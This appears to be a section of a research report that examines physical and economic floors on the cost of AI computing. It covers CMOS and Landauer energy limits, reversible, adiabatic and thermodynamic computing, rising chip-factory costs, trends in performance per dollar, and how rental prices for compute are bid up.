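Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, are much more pessimistic. They start from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an IEEE forecast compiled by chip specialists, in which the energy of the smallest logic signal falls only by about half before levelling off around 2030. They think engineers might get another factor of four before thermal noise becomes a problem, for a total of about eight. Noise becomes a problem this early because it affects the tiny channel inside each transistor, while a logic signal must also charge wires and neighbouring gates, which takes 30 to 40 times as much energy.

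Much of the gap between 8-fold and 200-fold arises because Frank and Edwards consider the energy of one signal, whereas Ho and colleagues also allow designers to use fewer signals per operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. Removing all that overhead would turn the 8-fold improvement into 80-fold, well within the model's range. Design has produced gains this large before. Frank and Edwards compare two record-holding supercomputers from 1997 and 2022 and find that efficiency rose about 42,000-fold, with better devices and better design each contributing a factor of about 200.

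Progress on voltage has been modest. The newest transistors from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, its 2-nanometre generation, work well below 0.6 volts, according to the technology writer Dave Lammers. That is only just within the model's range. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* argues that getting below 0.3 volts at a useful speed will take a revolutionary new transistor. Going from 0.6 to 0.3 volts would cut the energy used in the wires to a quarter.

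The US Department of Energy's programme on energy efficiency scaling has the more ambitious aim of doubling the efficiency of microelectronics every two years and reaching a 1,000-fold improvement by 2040, according to the national laboratory SLAC. This target relies on approaches beyond shrinking transistors. The programme was still working on its roadmap to "the next 1000X" at a meeting in September 2026.

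The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 21 years, until roughly 2043, and an 8-fold improvement would take eight, until about 2030. Progress may slow before either date. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024), in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm*, expect that it may slow but will not stop soon.

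A lower limit on energy use also limits how much work a chip can do, because a chip that gets too hot fails. Under the roadmap, manufacturers will fit in enough transistors by 2037 for almost 15 times as much computation per unit of area. Running them all at full speed would produce about eight times as much heat, the equivalent of a 700-watt chip drawing 5,600 watts. They could instead run at about a seventh of the speed, but the buyer would then be paying for transistors that are idle most of the time.

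### The electricity bill for a large training run

Consider a training run of 10^26 FLOP, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the bill is:

> cost = (10^26 ÷ FLOP per joule) ÷ 3,600,000 × $0.08

| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | Energy | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at its peak | 1.4 × 10^12 | 20 million kWh | $1.6 million |
| 8 times better (Frank and Edwards) | 1.1 × 10^13 | 2.5 million kWh | $200,000 |
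| Central CMOS limit (Ho and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10^14 | 96,000 kWh | $7,700 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FLOP (Forethought) | 3 × 10^19 | 0.9 kWh | 7 cents |

These sums assume that chips run at their peak, and they count only the electricity the chips use. Chips rarely reach their peak, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of it for the main phase of training. If an H100 still drew full power throughout, the $1.6 million would become $4.5 million to $10.6 million. Cooling, networking and the rest of the data centre also need electricity. If they add 50%, the total is between $7 million and $16 million. The same allowances would raise the $7,700 to between $33,000 and $77,000.

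The rows also differ in precision, with the Landauer figure for 8-bit numbers and the others for 16-bit ones. At 8 bits, the square rule would lower the central CMOS bill to about $1,900, still about 25,000 times the Landauer figure of 7 cents. But that figure assumes a machine that tolerates errors half the time. Using 83 times the Landauer limit per erasure to allow for noise, and 76 erasures per operation instead of 10, raises it to about $47.

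### What an energy floor would mean for access

A floor on energy alone would prevent very few actors from training the model in this example. At the central CMOS limit, a small company could afford the electricity, even with the allowances for idle capacity and cooling. At 8 times the H100's efficiency, the bill with the same allowances would be between $850,000 and $2 million, which many firms and universities could pay. Supplying the power would also be easier. Spread over 100 days at peak efficiency, the run needs about 8 megawatts with H100s but only 40 kilowatts at the central limit. Because the floor applies to each operation, training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations would keep lowering the bill after chips stopped improving.

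Energy is a more serious constraint on the largest developers. At the central limit, a run would have to reach about 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times the size of the example, before its electricity cost $100 million. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year-long run using as much energy as the world consumed in 2021 could reach about 10^35 FLOP, roughly 10 billion times the compute used for GPT-4. Such a limit could eventually stop the leaders from scaling up while doing little to stop followers from reproducing what the leaders had already built.

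The energy floor limits how many tokens a finished model can produce with a given amount of power. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and needs about two operations for each of them per token, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP. One kilowatt could therefore produce at most about 6,700 tokens a second at the H100's peak efficiency, and about 1.4 million at the central limit. Real systems would produce far fewer, because they also have to move the parameters out of memory. Chips also currently cost far more than the electricity to run them. In 2023, an H100 sold for about $30,000, while five years of power for it cost about $3,000.

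## Could other kinds of computer use less?

The Landauer limit applies only when a machine destroys information, and a computer doesn't have to destroy any. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that physics sets no minimum energy use for gates that keep all their information. In practice, the best-documented chip of this kind uses about 30% less energy than an ordinary one. Analogue machines could in theory save far more, but the hardware built so far is tiny. None of these designs has a minimum energy use high enough to keep anyone from building a dangerous system. Their main drawback is that they need extra hardware or run more slowly.

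### Computing without erasing

ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains that a reversible gate needs as many outputs as inputs, with each combination of inputs giving a different combination of outputs. An AND gate doesn't qualify because it turns two bits into one. The Toffoli gate does, using three bits, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c only if a and b are both 1.

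| a, b | Output if c = 0 | Output if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

All eight outputs differ, so the output is enough to work out the input. When c starts at 0, the third output bit is a AND b, so the gate can replace an AND gate. Running the gate a second time undoes the first run. For example, 1, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, 1 and then 1, 1, 0 again. Toffoli gates can carry out any computation an ordinary chip can.

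But every AND uses up a fresh zero, so a long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer concluded that the idea was a dead end. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The machine runs the calculation forward, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backward, which turns every intermediate result back into a zero. This takes twice as long, and the machine still needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results at the halfway point.

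In 1989, Bennett showed how to use much less memory. For example, a machine can split a calculation into 32 parts and save its state after each one. It then reruns the first 31 parts backward to clear the saved states it no longer needs, making 63 runs in total. If it also splits each part into 32 in the same way, the calculation has 1,024 segments and takes 63 × 63 = 3,969 segment runs, about four times as many as on an ordinary computer. It never holds more than 63 saved states. Splitting the calculation in two at each of ten levels would need only 11 saved states, but about 58 times as many runs as on an ordinary computer.

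Very little of the information in a training run has to be lost. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, calculated the least heat released when a computer fits a line to data and then erases the data:

> minimum heat = kT ln 2 × (bits of information in the data − bits in the fitted slope)

The same rule gives less than a millionth of a joule for 15 trillion tokens of text, at no more than 17 bits each. Almost all of the minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires for training on a digital chip therefore comes from erasing intermediate results, which reversible logic can avoid.

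### Moving charge gently

Landauer's heat is a tiny part of what chips waste. Even at the lowest level on the industry's roadmap, a logic signal takes about 2 × 10^-16 joules, roughly 70,000 times the Landauer limit. Adiabatic circuits recover most of this energy by raising and lowering the voltage gradually. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) gives the standard formula:

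> heat per switch = (2RC ÷ ramp time) × heat in an ordinary gate

RC, the circuit's resistance R times its capacitance C, is roughly the time the circuit takes to charge when connected abruptly. A ramp 20 times as long as RC cuts the heat to a tenth, and one 200 times as long cuts it to a hundredth. The rest of the energy flows back to the power supply, usually a resonator, in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum.

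These circuits need reversible logic because they can discharge a wire gradually only if they still have a record of the bit on it. The supply must start at the wire's own voltage, which depends on that bit. Without the record, the wire discharges abruptly and the circuit loses the full signal energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, treats this loss as the main reason to make them reversible, rather than the much smaller Landauer heat.

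Slowing down helps only up to a point because of leakage. If doubling the ramp time halves the heat from switching and doubles the heat from leakage, the total is lowest when the two are equal. Frank and Edwards included this trade-off in their projections and found that adiabatic chips could be up to 100 times as efficient as the best conventional designs, or 400 times at equal voltage. But the 400-fold gain assumes a chip drawing a hundredth of a watt, compared with 700 watts for an H100. The projections also leave out the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) had earlier estimated a 10-fold gain with a fairly leaky 32-nanometre transistor and up to 10,000-fold with future low-leakage ones.

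### What adiabatic chips have achieved

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, most of them with inductors outside the chip to recycle the energy. The recycling has to be very efficient, because about as much power flows into the chip as into a conventional one, and the only saving is the energy the supply recovers. At Sandia National Laboratories, Frank's group designed a resonator that would lose only about 0.2% of its energy per cycle, according to a simulation with a simple load. The group sent a test chip for manufacture in 2020, but the energy figures Frank and Edwards presented in 2023 were also simulated.

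Frank now works at Vaire, a London company that has built a chip called Ice River with reversible logic and a resonator on the same piece of silicon. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in tests in August 2025, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a conventional driver used 1.41 times as much energy as Vaire's on an adding circuit, and 1.77 times as much on a simple bank of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. The chip ran at 500 million cycles a second.

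Vaire made these measurements itself, and Kahn (2025) noted in *Fortune* that nobody had independently verified the early results. Kahn also reported that the company expected to halve the electricity used for many computations. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie (2026) still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

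A 30% saving is also less than conventional chips may gain from a new generation. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports IBM's claim that its latest experimental chip is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometre predecessor from 2021. Ice River uses a much older 22-nanometre process. Its saving might carry over to newer ones, but Vaire has yet to show this.

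Cost is a bigger obstacle. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told the website FirstPrinciples that halving an adiabatic chip's speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. That is the energy used per second. The energy used per operation falls by half, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip with half the electricity. But if each chip cost $30,000, like an H100, and used $3,000 of electricity over five years, the buyer would spend $30,000 on the second chip to save $1,500. In general, doubling the number of chips saves money only if a chip's lifetime electricity costs more than twice as much as the chip.

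Supporters reply that cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves space, materials and cooling. They add that adiabatic switching could use transistors that future conventional chips would have to leave idle to avoid overheating. Both arguments are stronger if chips get much cheaper but electricity doesn't.

### Letting physics do the arithmetic

An analogue computer represents numbers as continuous quantities, such as voltages, and lets their physical interactions do the calculation. A thermodynamic computer is an analogue machine that also makes use of thermal noise. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, asked how little energy an ideal machine of this kind could use. He imagined a neural network whose layers are connected by springs:

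> energy = (stiffness ÷ 2) × sum of (actual value − value the layer should have)²

The energy is zero only when every layer has the correct value for the input. The operator fixes the input, and the rest of the machine settles into the answer. If the operator changes the input slowly, the machine stays at the bottom of an energy valley and returns any work put in. Unlike Landauer's bit, which had two valleys, Tkachenko's machine has only one for each input, so it has nothing to erase.

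A real machine has to finish in a reasonable time, and moving its parts quickly causes friction. Tkachenko found that the least energy at the fastest useful speed is about kT for each value in the widest layer. A digital chip's Landauer cost instead grows with the number of multiplications, which is far larger. His order-of-magnitude estimates are:

| Energy per token, in joules | Current hardware | Landauer limit for a 16-bit digital chip | Ideal physical network, full speed | Ideal physical network, very slow |
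|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a 65-billion-parameter model | 1 | 10^-8 | 10^-14 | 0 |
| Training a 671-billion-parameter model | 0.1 | 10^-8 | 10^-14 | 10^-22 |

Training takes some energy however slowly the machine runs, because the machine must set each parameter firmly enough to stand out from thermal noise. This takes a few kT per parameter, or a few billionths of a joule for the whole model. Tkachenko's conclusion that the energy thermodynamics requires of a neural network goes to memory rather than arithmetic is true of a very slow machine. At full speed, his figures imply that moving from one training example to the next takes about 100 million times as much energy as setting the parameters.

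The calculation assumes ideal components and layers that each compute a weighted sum followed by a simple function. It leaves out attention, a central operation in transformers, and the energy needed to convert data, read out results, correct errors and hold the parameters in place after training. Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a network with 1,510 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the work came within 4% of the predicted minimum. Accuracy fell to chance when the work dropped below the level of thermal noise.

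*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2025) also simulates a machine that recognises handwritten digits. Whitelam first trained an ordinary neural network, then adjusted a model of a 74-unit thermodynamic computer until its units approximated the network's internal values. The simulated machine got 92.0% of test images right, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary network. Whitelam estimates that a physical version would use about 10^5 kT per image and a digital chip about 5 × 10^12 kT, more than 10 million times as much. The estimate is for a toy network, and it compares the idealised energy of a machine nobody has built with the practical energy of digital arithmetic.

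Hardware is at a much earlier stage. Tkachenko cites a working analogue processor with eight cells, which can invert small matrices, and an all-transistor design whose developers project that it could match a graphics chip on an image test with about 10,000 times less energy. In January 2026, researchers at MIT published designs for silicon structures that calculate with heat flow. The structures were over 99% accurate at simple matrix multiplication, but only in simulation, and a language model would need millions of them, according to Live Science's *MIT designs computing component that uses waste heat*.

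### Noise, precision and moving data

Analogue machines need much more energy to compute more precisely. For each extra bit, the machine must distinguish levels half as far apart, so the signal must be twice as large relative to the noise. By Tkachenko's formula, this takes four times the energy at a given speed. Going from 8 to 16 bits would therefore multiply the energy by about 65,000. For digital chips, Ho and colleagues used a rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the same change would multiply it by four. Neural networks can often work with few bits, so this is less of a problem for AI than for most computing.

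Moving data in and out could cancel most of the energy saving on a small network. Whitelam's digital network does 26,432 multiplications per image, and his thermodynamic machine has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. If converting each input or output between digital and analogue form took as much energy as one digital multiplication, the advantage would shrink from over 10 million-fold to about 33-fold. Larger networks would keep more of the advantage because multiplications grow faster than inputs and outputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications but only 20,000 conversions, so the same assumption gives a 5,000-fold advantage.

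Deep networks would also be slow. In Tkachenko's model, a change spreads through the layers like a random walk, so the settling time grows with the square of the depth. At the basic response time of existing thermodynamic computers, about a microsecond, a 100-layer network would take about a hundredth of a second to settle and roughly ten times longer to give a reliable answer. Faster components or many machines running in parallel would help, though parallel machines would again cost more to build.

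Manufacturing variation between devices can spoil a calculation that depends on their exact physical properties. Whitelam suggests training a digital model first and then fine-tuning each device.

Cooling a machine can reduce noise and leakage. A superconducting memory bit at −269°C uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit (Amir 2026, *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*). But even an ideal refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need more.

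Some critics doubt that any computer could run while releasing almost no heat. The philosopher of physics John Norton argues that thermal fluctuations would disrupt tiny devices unless each step released some heat. Even if he is right, the electricity could cost very little. If every FLOP took 1,000 steps and each step had to release 3 kT, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 345 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $28 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

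### Who could use these machines?

Physics therefore sets no minimum energy use that would matter to someone trying to reproduce a dangerous system. On conventional chips at their likely limit, the electricity for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $7,700. A machine that used a hundredth as much energy would save about $7,600, too little to change who can afford the run. The developers of the largest systems would gain more, because their data centres need so much power.

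Adiabatic chips may not need new factories. Vaire made Ice River with an existing manufacturing process, and Earley told eeNews Europe that the company's logic works with almost any process. If so, any company that can order custom chips could eventually order adiabatic ones, provided it also had specialised design software and engineers who know how to use it.

Superconducting or heat-based machines might require new production lines. At first, only large chipmakers and the governments or technology companies that fund them could build such machines. Smaller developers would have to buy or rent the machines from these makers, who could refuse. But refusal would not stop a developer that could still train the same model on conventional chips.

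Analogue machines might also make a capability harder to copy. A network trained directly in a physical device has no file of weights to download. To make copies, developers can train a model digitally and load its parameters into many devices, as Whitelam proposes, but a thief could then steal the parameter file.

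## Do rising chip-factory costs stop computing from getting cheaper?

Rising factory costs have not stopped computing from getting cheaper, and they are unlikely to do so by themselves. Each generation of chip factory costs more than the last, but making the processor's silicon accounts for only about 1% of the cost of an hour of AI computing. AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 50% a year since 2023. Rising factory costs have more clearly reduced the number of companies that make the most advanced chips, which has fallen to three, though far more companies can buy or rent them.

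### What an hour of computing costs

Epoch AI estimates that owning and running an American data centre with 1 gigawatt of Nvidia GB200 servers costs $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71%, and 14% more power for cooling and other overheads.

A GB200 rack holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site has room for roughly 550,000 chips, each costing about $1.75 an hour. Combining Epoch AI's cost model with its other estimates gives a rough breakdown. A gigawatt of servers typically requires $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of other capital. Nvidia's B200 chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000, according to *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. To convert a purchase into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies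 the price by 0.24 for computing equipment and 0.13 for buildings, which covers wear and the return that investors expect.

| Part of the cost | Approximate cents per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Memory | 8 |
| Packaging and other parts of the chip module | 7 |
| Logic dies (the silicon that does the arithmetic) | 2.5 |
| Gap between the chip's production cost and its price | 78 |
| Networking and the rest of the server | 52.5 |
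| Building, power and cooling equipment, land | 37.5 |
| Electricity | 12 |
| Total | about $2 |

The total is higher than $1.75 because the capital estimates come from a separate study, and including staff, maintenance and taxes would raise it further. Nvidia sells most of these chips inside complete servers, probably at lower margins, so it is hard to separate the chip's markup from the price of the rest of the server.

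Capital costs far more than electricity. Each chip needs $54,000 of computing equipment and uses about $1,070 of electricity a year. Free electricity would make an hour of computing only 6% cheaper. The equipment's lifespan affects the cost far more. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. That difference is ten times the site's annual power bill.

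Industry estimates lead to the same conclusion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the broker Bernstein's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity costs $35 billion to build. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation, according to Mujtaba in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. He puts electricity at $1.3 billion a year, twice Epoch AI's figure, and the hardware's yearly loss in value at six times his electricity figure.

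### Rock's law

The cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years, according to an observation named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. In March 2025 TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, an average of at most $27.5 billion per factory. The most expensive machines in these factories use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and its newest model costs around €350 million.

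A more expensive factory can still produce cheaper computing if it makes enough chips, or chips that do more. Factories make chips on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres wide. Epoch AI puts the price of a wafer for the B200 at $17,000. About 64 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on one, and if 60% work, the 38 good dies cost about $450 each. The B200 uses two, which gives Epoch AI's figure of $900 for its logic.

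Suppose an old factory cost $10 billion and a new one costs $20 billion. Each can process 50,000 wafers a month, or 3 million over the five years in which its owner expects to recover the investment. Materials, labour and power add $4,000 per wafer in the old factory and $5,000 in the new one. The new factory's dies are the same size but do twice as much computation. These round numbers are illustrative and leave out interest.

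| | Old factory, full | New factory, full | New factory, half full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory cost per wafer | $3,333 | $6,667 | $13,333 |
| Total cost per wafer | $7,333 | $11,667 | $18,333 |
| Cost per good die | $193 | $307 | $482 |
| Cost per old die's worth of computation | $193 | $154 | $241 |

The new factory makes computation 20% cheaper than the old one when it is full and 25% more expensive when it is half full, and it breaks even at 69% of capacity. Rising factory costs (Rock's law) therefore stop computation from getting cheaper only if demand grows too slowly to fill the new factories, or if each generation of chips improves too little.

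The four largest AI chip designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Only 13% to 14% of that went to logic dies. In 2025 this was about $7 billion, less than the cost of one new factory. Makers of phones and other computers also help cover the cost of factories. As AI chips take up more of the newest production lines, factory owners will depend more on AI spending, and a slump could leave their factories half-full.

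Even a large rise in wafer prices would have a limited effect on the price of computing. Doubling the price of a wafer would add $900 to the cost of the B200's logic and about 1% to the cost of a chip-hour. If Nvidia raised its price in proportion to its costs, the increase would be about 7%. Memory matters more, and its share of component spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

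### Has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

For decades, the number of transistors on a wafer rose faster than the wafer's price with each generation of factories, so the cost per transistor fell. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's law was dead and that the era of falling chip prices was over. Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, said that Moore's law was alive. They were partly talking about different things, since Moore's law in its usual form concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which can keep growing after transistors stop getting cheaper.

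The answer depends on what the chip contains. According to press reports, TSMC charges about $30,000 for a wafer made with its newest process, called 2-nanometre. To match the cost per transistor of an older process with $17,000 wafers, the new one would have to pack transistors 1.76 times as densely. Circuits that do arithmetic have shrunk by roughly that much over the same generations, but the memory cells on the same chip have shrunk far less. If the new process packs arithmetic circuits 1.9 times as densely and memory cells 1.2 times, a chip with only arithmetic circuits would cost 7% less to make. A chip whose area was half arithmetic and half memory on the older process would cost 20% more.

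The cost per transistor may well have stopped falling for many designs. But buyers of AI chips care about cost per computation, which can fall when designers use transistors better, when newer transistors switch faster or when sellers charge less. In late 2024 the GB200 offered 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, although their chips come from versions of the same 5-nanometre generation.

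### How fast performance per dollar is growing

To measure the trend, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, after adjusting for inflation. Performance is measured as the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's measured performance. The fitted trend is the 49% yearly growth used earlier, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%.

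Computing power per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 1.4-fold a year. An older Epoch AI study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 found a doubling every two and a half years, or 1.3-fold a year. A range of 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year therefore covers most of the evidence. The recent series is weak evidence for the top of that range because it is short and ends in a jump.

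These figures use peak performance. Like the series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), they include only the chip's purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings.

Prices also include the designer's profit. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's markup. An outside customer would not get Google's price. Some of the measured growth in performance per dollar could also come from changes in markups, which production costs do not limit in the same way.

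### Are hardware gains nearly exhausted?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argues that memory limits the gains from smaller transistors. Shrinking transistors reduces the energy and time needed to move data much less than it reduces those needed for arithmetic. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. A designer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but the memory could not supply them with data.

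Dettmers argues that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once. His list includes tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together), high-bandwidth memory, and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. He has studied these formats himself and expects any further change to trade speed against memory. Better design of whole racks could still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

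Epoch AI's prices contradict the claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018 but give some support to the idea of a slowdown. In constant dollars, the GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and about 3.6 times as much as the A100 of 2020. That implies growth of about 1.8-fold a year from the P100 to the A100, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores, and 1.3-fold a year since. Dettmers also has a point about the latest step, because the GB300's advantage over the GB200 in peak performance comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

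Chips have also become faster without a change of number format. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year and credited this to more transistors, better manufacturing and specialised design. However, this is performance per chip, and newer chips also cost more.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that hardware faces constraints but thinks developers waste most of the computing power they have. Recent training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often used only about 20% of their chips' peak performance, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. He expects better software and training with 4-bit numbers to bring another tenfold improvement. He also pointed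 out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, before developers had used clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

Developers have since used such clusters. Huang wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). But a bigger cluster does not make each operation cheaper, so this part of Fu's reply is about how capable models can become rather than what a fixed capability costs.

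Fu's point about waste does concern cost, but the possible savings are also limited. Going from 20% of peak to 100% would make training five times cheaper, and halving the length of the numbers might double that. Together they give the tenfold improvement, which growth of 1.49-fold a year would match in less than six years, and no real program reaches 100%. Dettmers and Fu are therefore more compatible than their titles imply, since Dettmers expects little more from new chips and Fu expects a large but finite gain from using chips better.

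Dettmers's argument seems right about individual features but too strong about their total effect. Designers have kept finding new features for longer than his argument allows, and energy efficiency can still improve at least several-fold before reaching its limits. The evidence fits a gradual slowdown better than a sudden stop. More competition could also lower prices without better transistors. PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, in which Dettmers and Fu discussed the question, included a wider variety of hardware among the developments to watch in 2026.

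### Few makers, many buyers

In 2001 more than twenty companies could make chips with the most advanced process. In 2018 the American manufacturer GlobalFoundries stopped developing the next generation, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel. They are still the only three at the leading edge in 2026, although the Japanese company Rapidus plans to join them. China's SMIC is a few generations behind.

Production of AI chips is even more concentrated than this count implies. According to Epoch AI, TSMC has most of the world's capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre generations and controls nearly all the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Besides a factory costing over $20 billion, a newcomer would need ASML's machines, suppliers of memory and packaging, and years of experience in increasing the share of working chips on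 each wafer.

Buying computation takes far less money than building a chip factory. At $2 a chip-hour, using a thousand GB200 chips for 100 days would cost $4.8 million, which many companies and universities could afford. That is about one in five thousand of the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips Nvidia was expected to ship. If rising factory costs drove out another manufacturer, this would hardly change unless the remaining ones raised prices or refused to sell. Governments can restrict or track chips because so few companies make them, but expensive factories do not by themselves keep buyers away.

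The best chips are off limits to China, but this makes computing there only modestly more expensive, at least for those who can get Huawei's chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system costs about $8 million and performs nearly twice as many operations per second as a GB200 rack, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. Matching one GB200 rack's performance therefore costs just over $4 million, compared with $3.4 million for the rack's own computing hardware by Bernstein's estimate. Huawei's system uses much more power, but a 400-megawatt data centre costs $1.6 billion less to build in China. It is less clear how many chips China can produce without foreign help, since the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's AI chips in 2024.

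Dettmers notes that large models run most cheaply when an operator spreads them over many chips and keeps those chips busy with many users. A small operator pays more per token, even if it owns its chips, but Dettmers expects better software to close the gap.

### If progress at the leading edge stopped

Even if no company ever built a more advanced factory, chips could still get cheaper for some time, partly because manufacturers learn to waste less. Raising the share of working dies from 40% to 70%, the range Epoch AI considers plausible for the B200, would cut the cost of each working die from about $660 to $380. Failed packaging costs even more, because it destroys the memory along with the processor. It now adds about $1,000 to the cost of each B200, but would add only about $200 if 95% of packages worked.

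Factory owners would also finish paying off their construction costs. In the earlier example, a wafer from the new factory costs $11,667 while the owner recovers the investment and $5,000 afterwards. The owner would not have to pass on the saving, but rivals would have a fixed target to catch up with, and the number of leading manufacturers could grow again. Part of the saving is temporary because machines eventually wear out.

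The largest saving might come from keeping chips longer. Owners now replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same power and space. If new chips were no better, old ones would stay useful until they broke. Small buyers could also get computing power more cheaply by buying used chips, as long as the sellers had no better use for them.

If a GB200 chip achieves 25% of its peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 44 million chip-hours.

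| What the user pays for | Cost per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at current prices | $1.98 | $88 million |
| Everything, with chips sold at production cost | $1.20 | $53 million |
| Building and electricity, with computing equipment paid off | $0.50 | $22 million |
| Electricity alone | $0.12 | $5.4 million |

The cost in the last row is one-sixteenth of that in the first, a drop equal to about seven years of recent progress in chips. This case is extreme because it leaves out maintenance and staff and assumes that nobody else would pay to use the machines. The third row is more realistic, and its $22 million run would still be too expensive for most small organisations. Without further improvement in chips, the cost could fall further only if construction or electricity got cheaper, or if better methods needed fewer operations.

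## Can prices stay high when production costs fall?

The price of computing can stay well above its production cost for years, but only while sellers can't add enough capacity or can avoid competing. In 2026 a shortage of chips and memory made H100s more expensive to rent than a year earlier, although newer chips do the same work for less. The compute needed for a fixed capability still fell faster than rents rose, at least on the central estimate of sixfold per year. The shortage therefore delayed buyers with small budgets but did not set a lasting minimum cost.

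### How buyers bid up the rent

Owning and running a GB200 chip costs about $2 an hour, including the return that investors expect. Suppose companies can use a chip to do work worth $10 an hour. A company that rents one for $2 gains $8, so a company without a chip would still profit by offering $3, and another by offering $4. If there are more such companies than chips, they will bid the rent up to close to $10.

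An owner who keeps the chip for its own project gives up the $10 an hour that a tenant would have paid, so it faces the same price as the tenant. Economists call this forgone rent an opportunity cost.

A rent of $10 an hour also attracts new supply. A chip and its share of the data centre cost roughly $80,000, and renting them out around the clock at that rate would bring in $87,600 a year. As investors add chips, owners have to find users whose work is worth less. Suppose the first million chips do work worth $10 an hour, the next million $5 and the next two million $3. With 1.5 million chips, the rent is about $5, and with 3 million it is about $3, even for users whose work is worth $10. Investors keep adding chips until the rent falls to $2.

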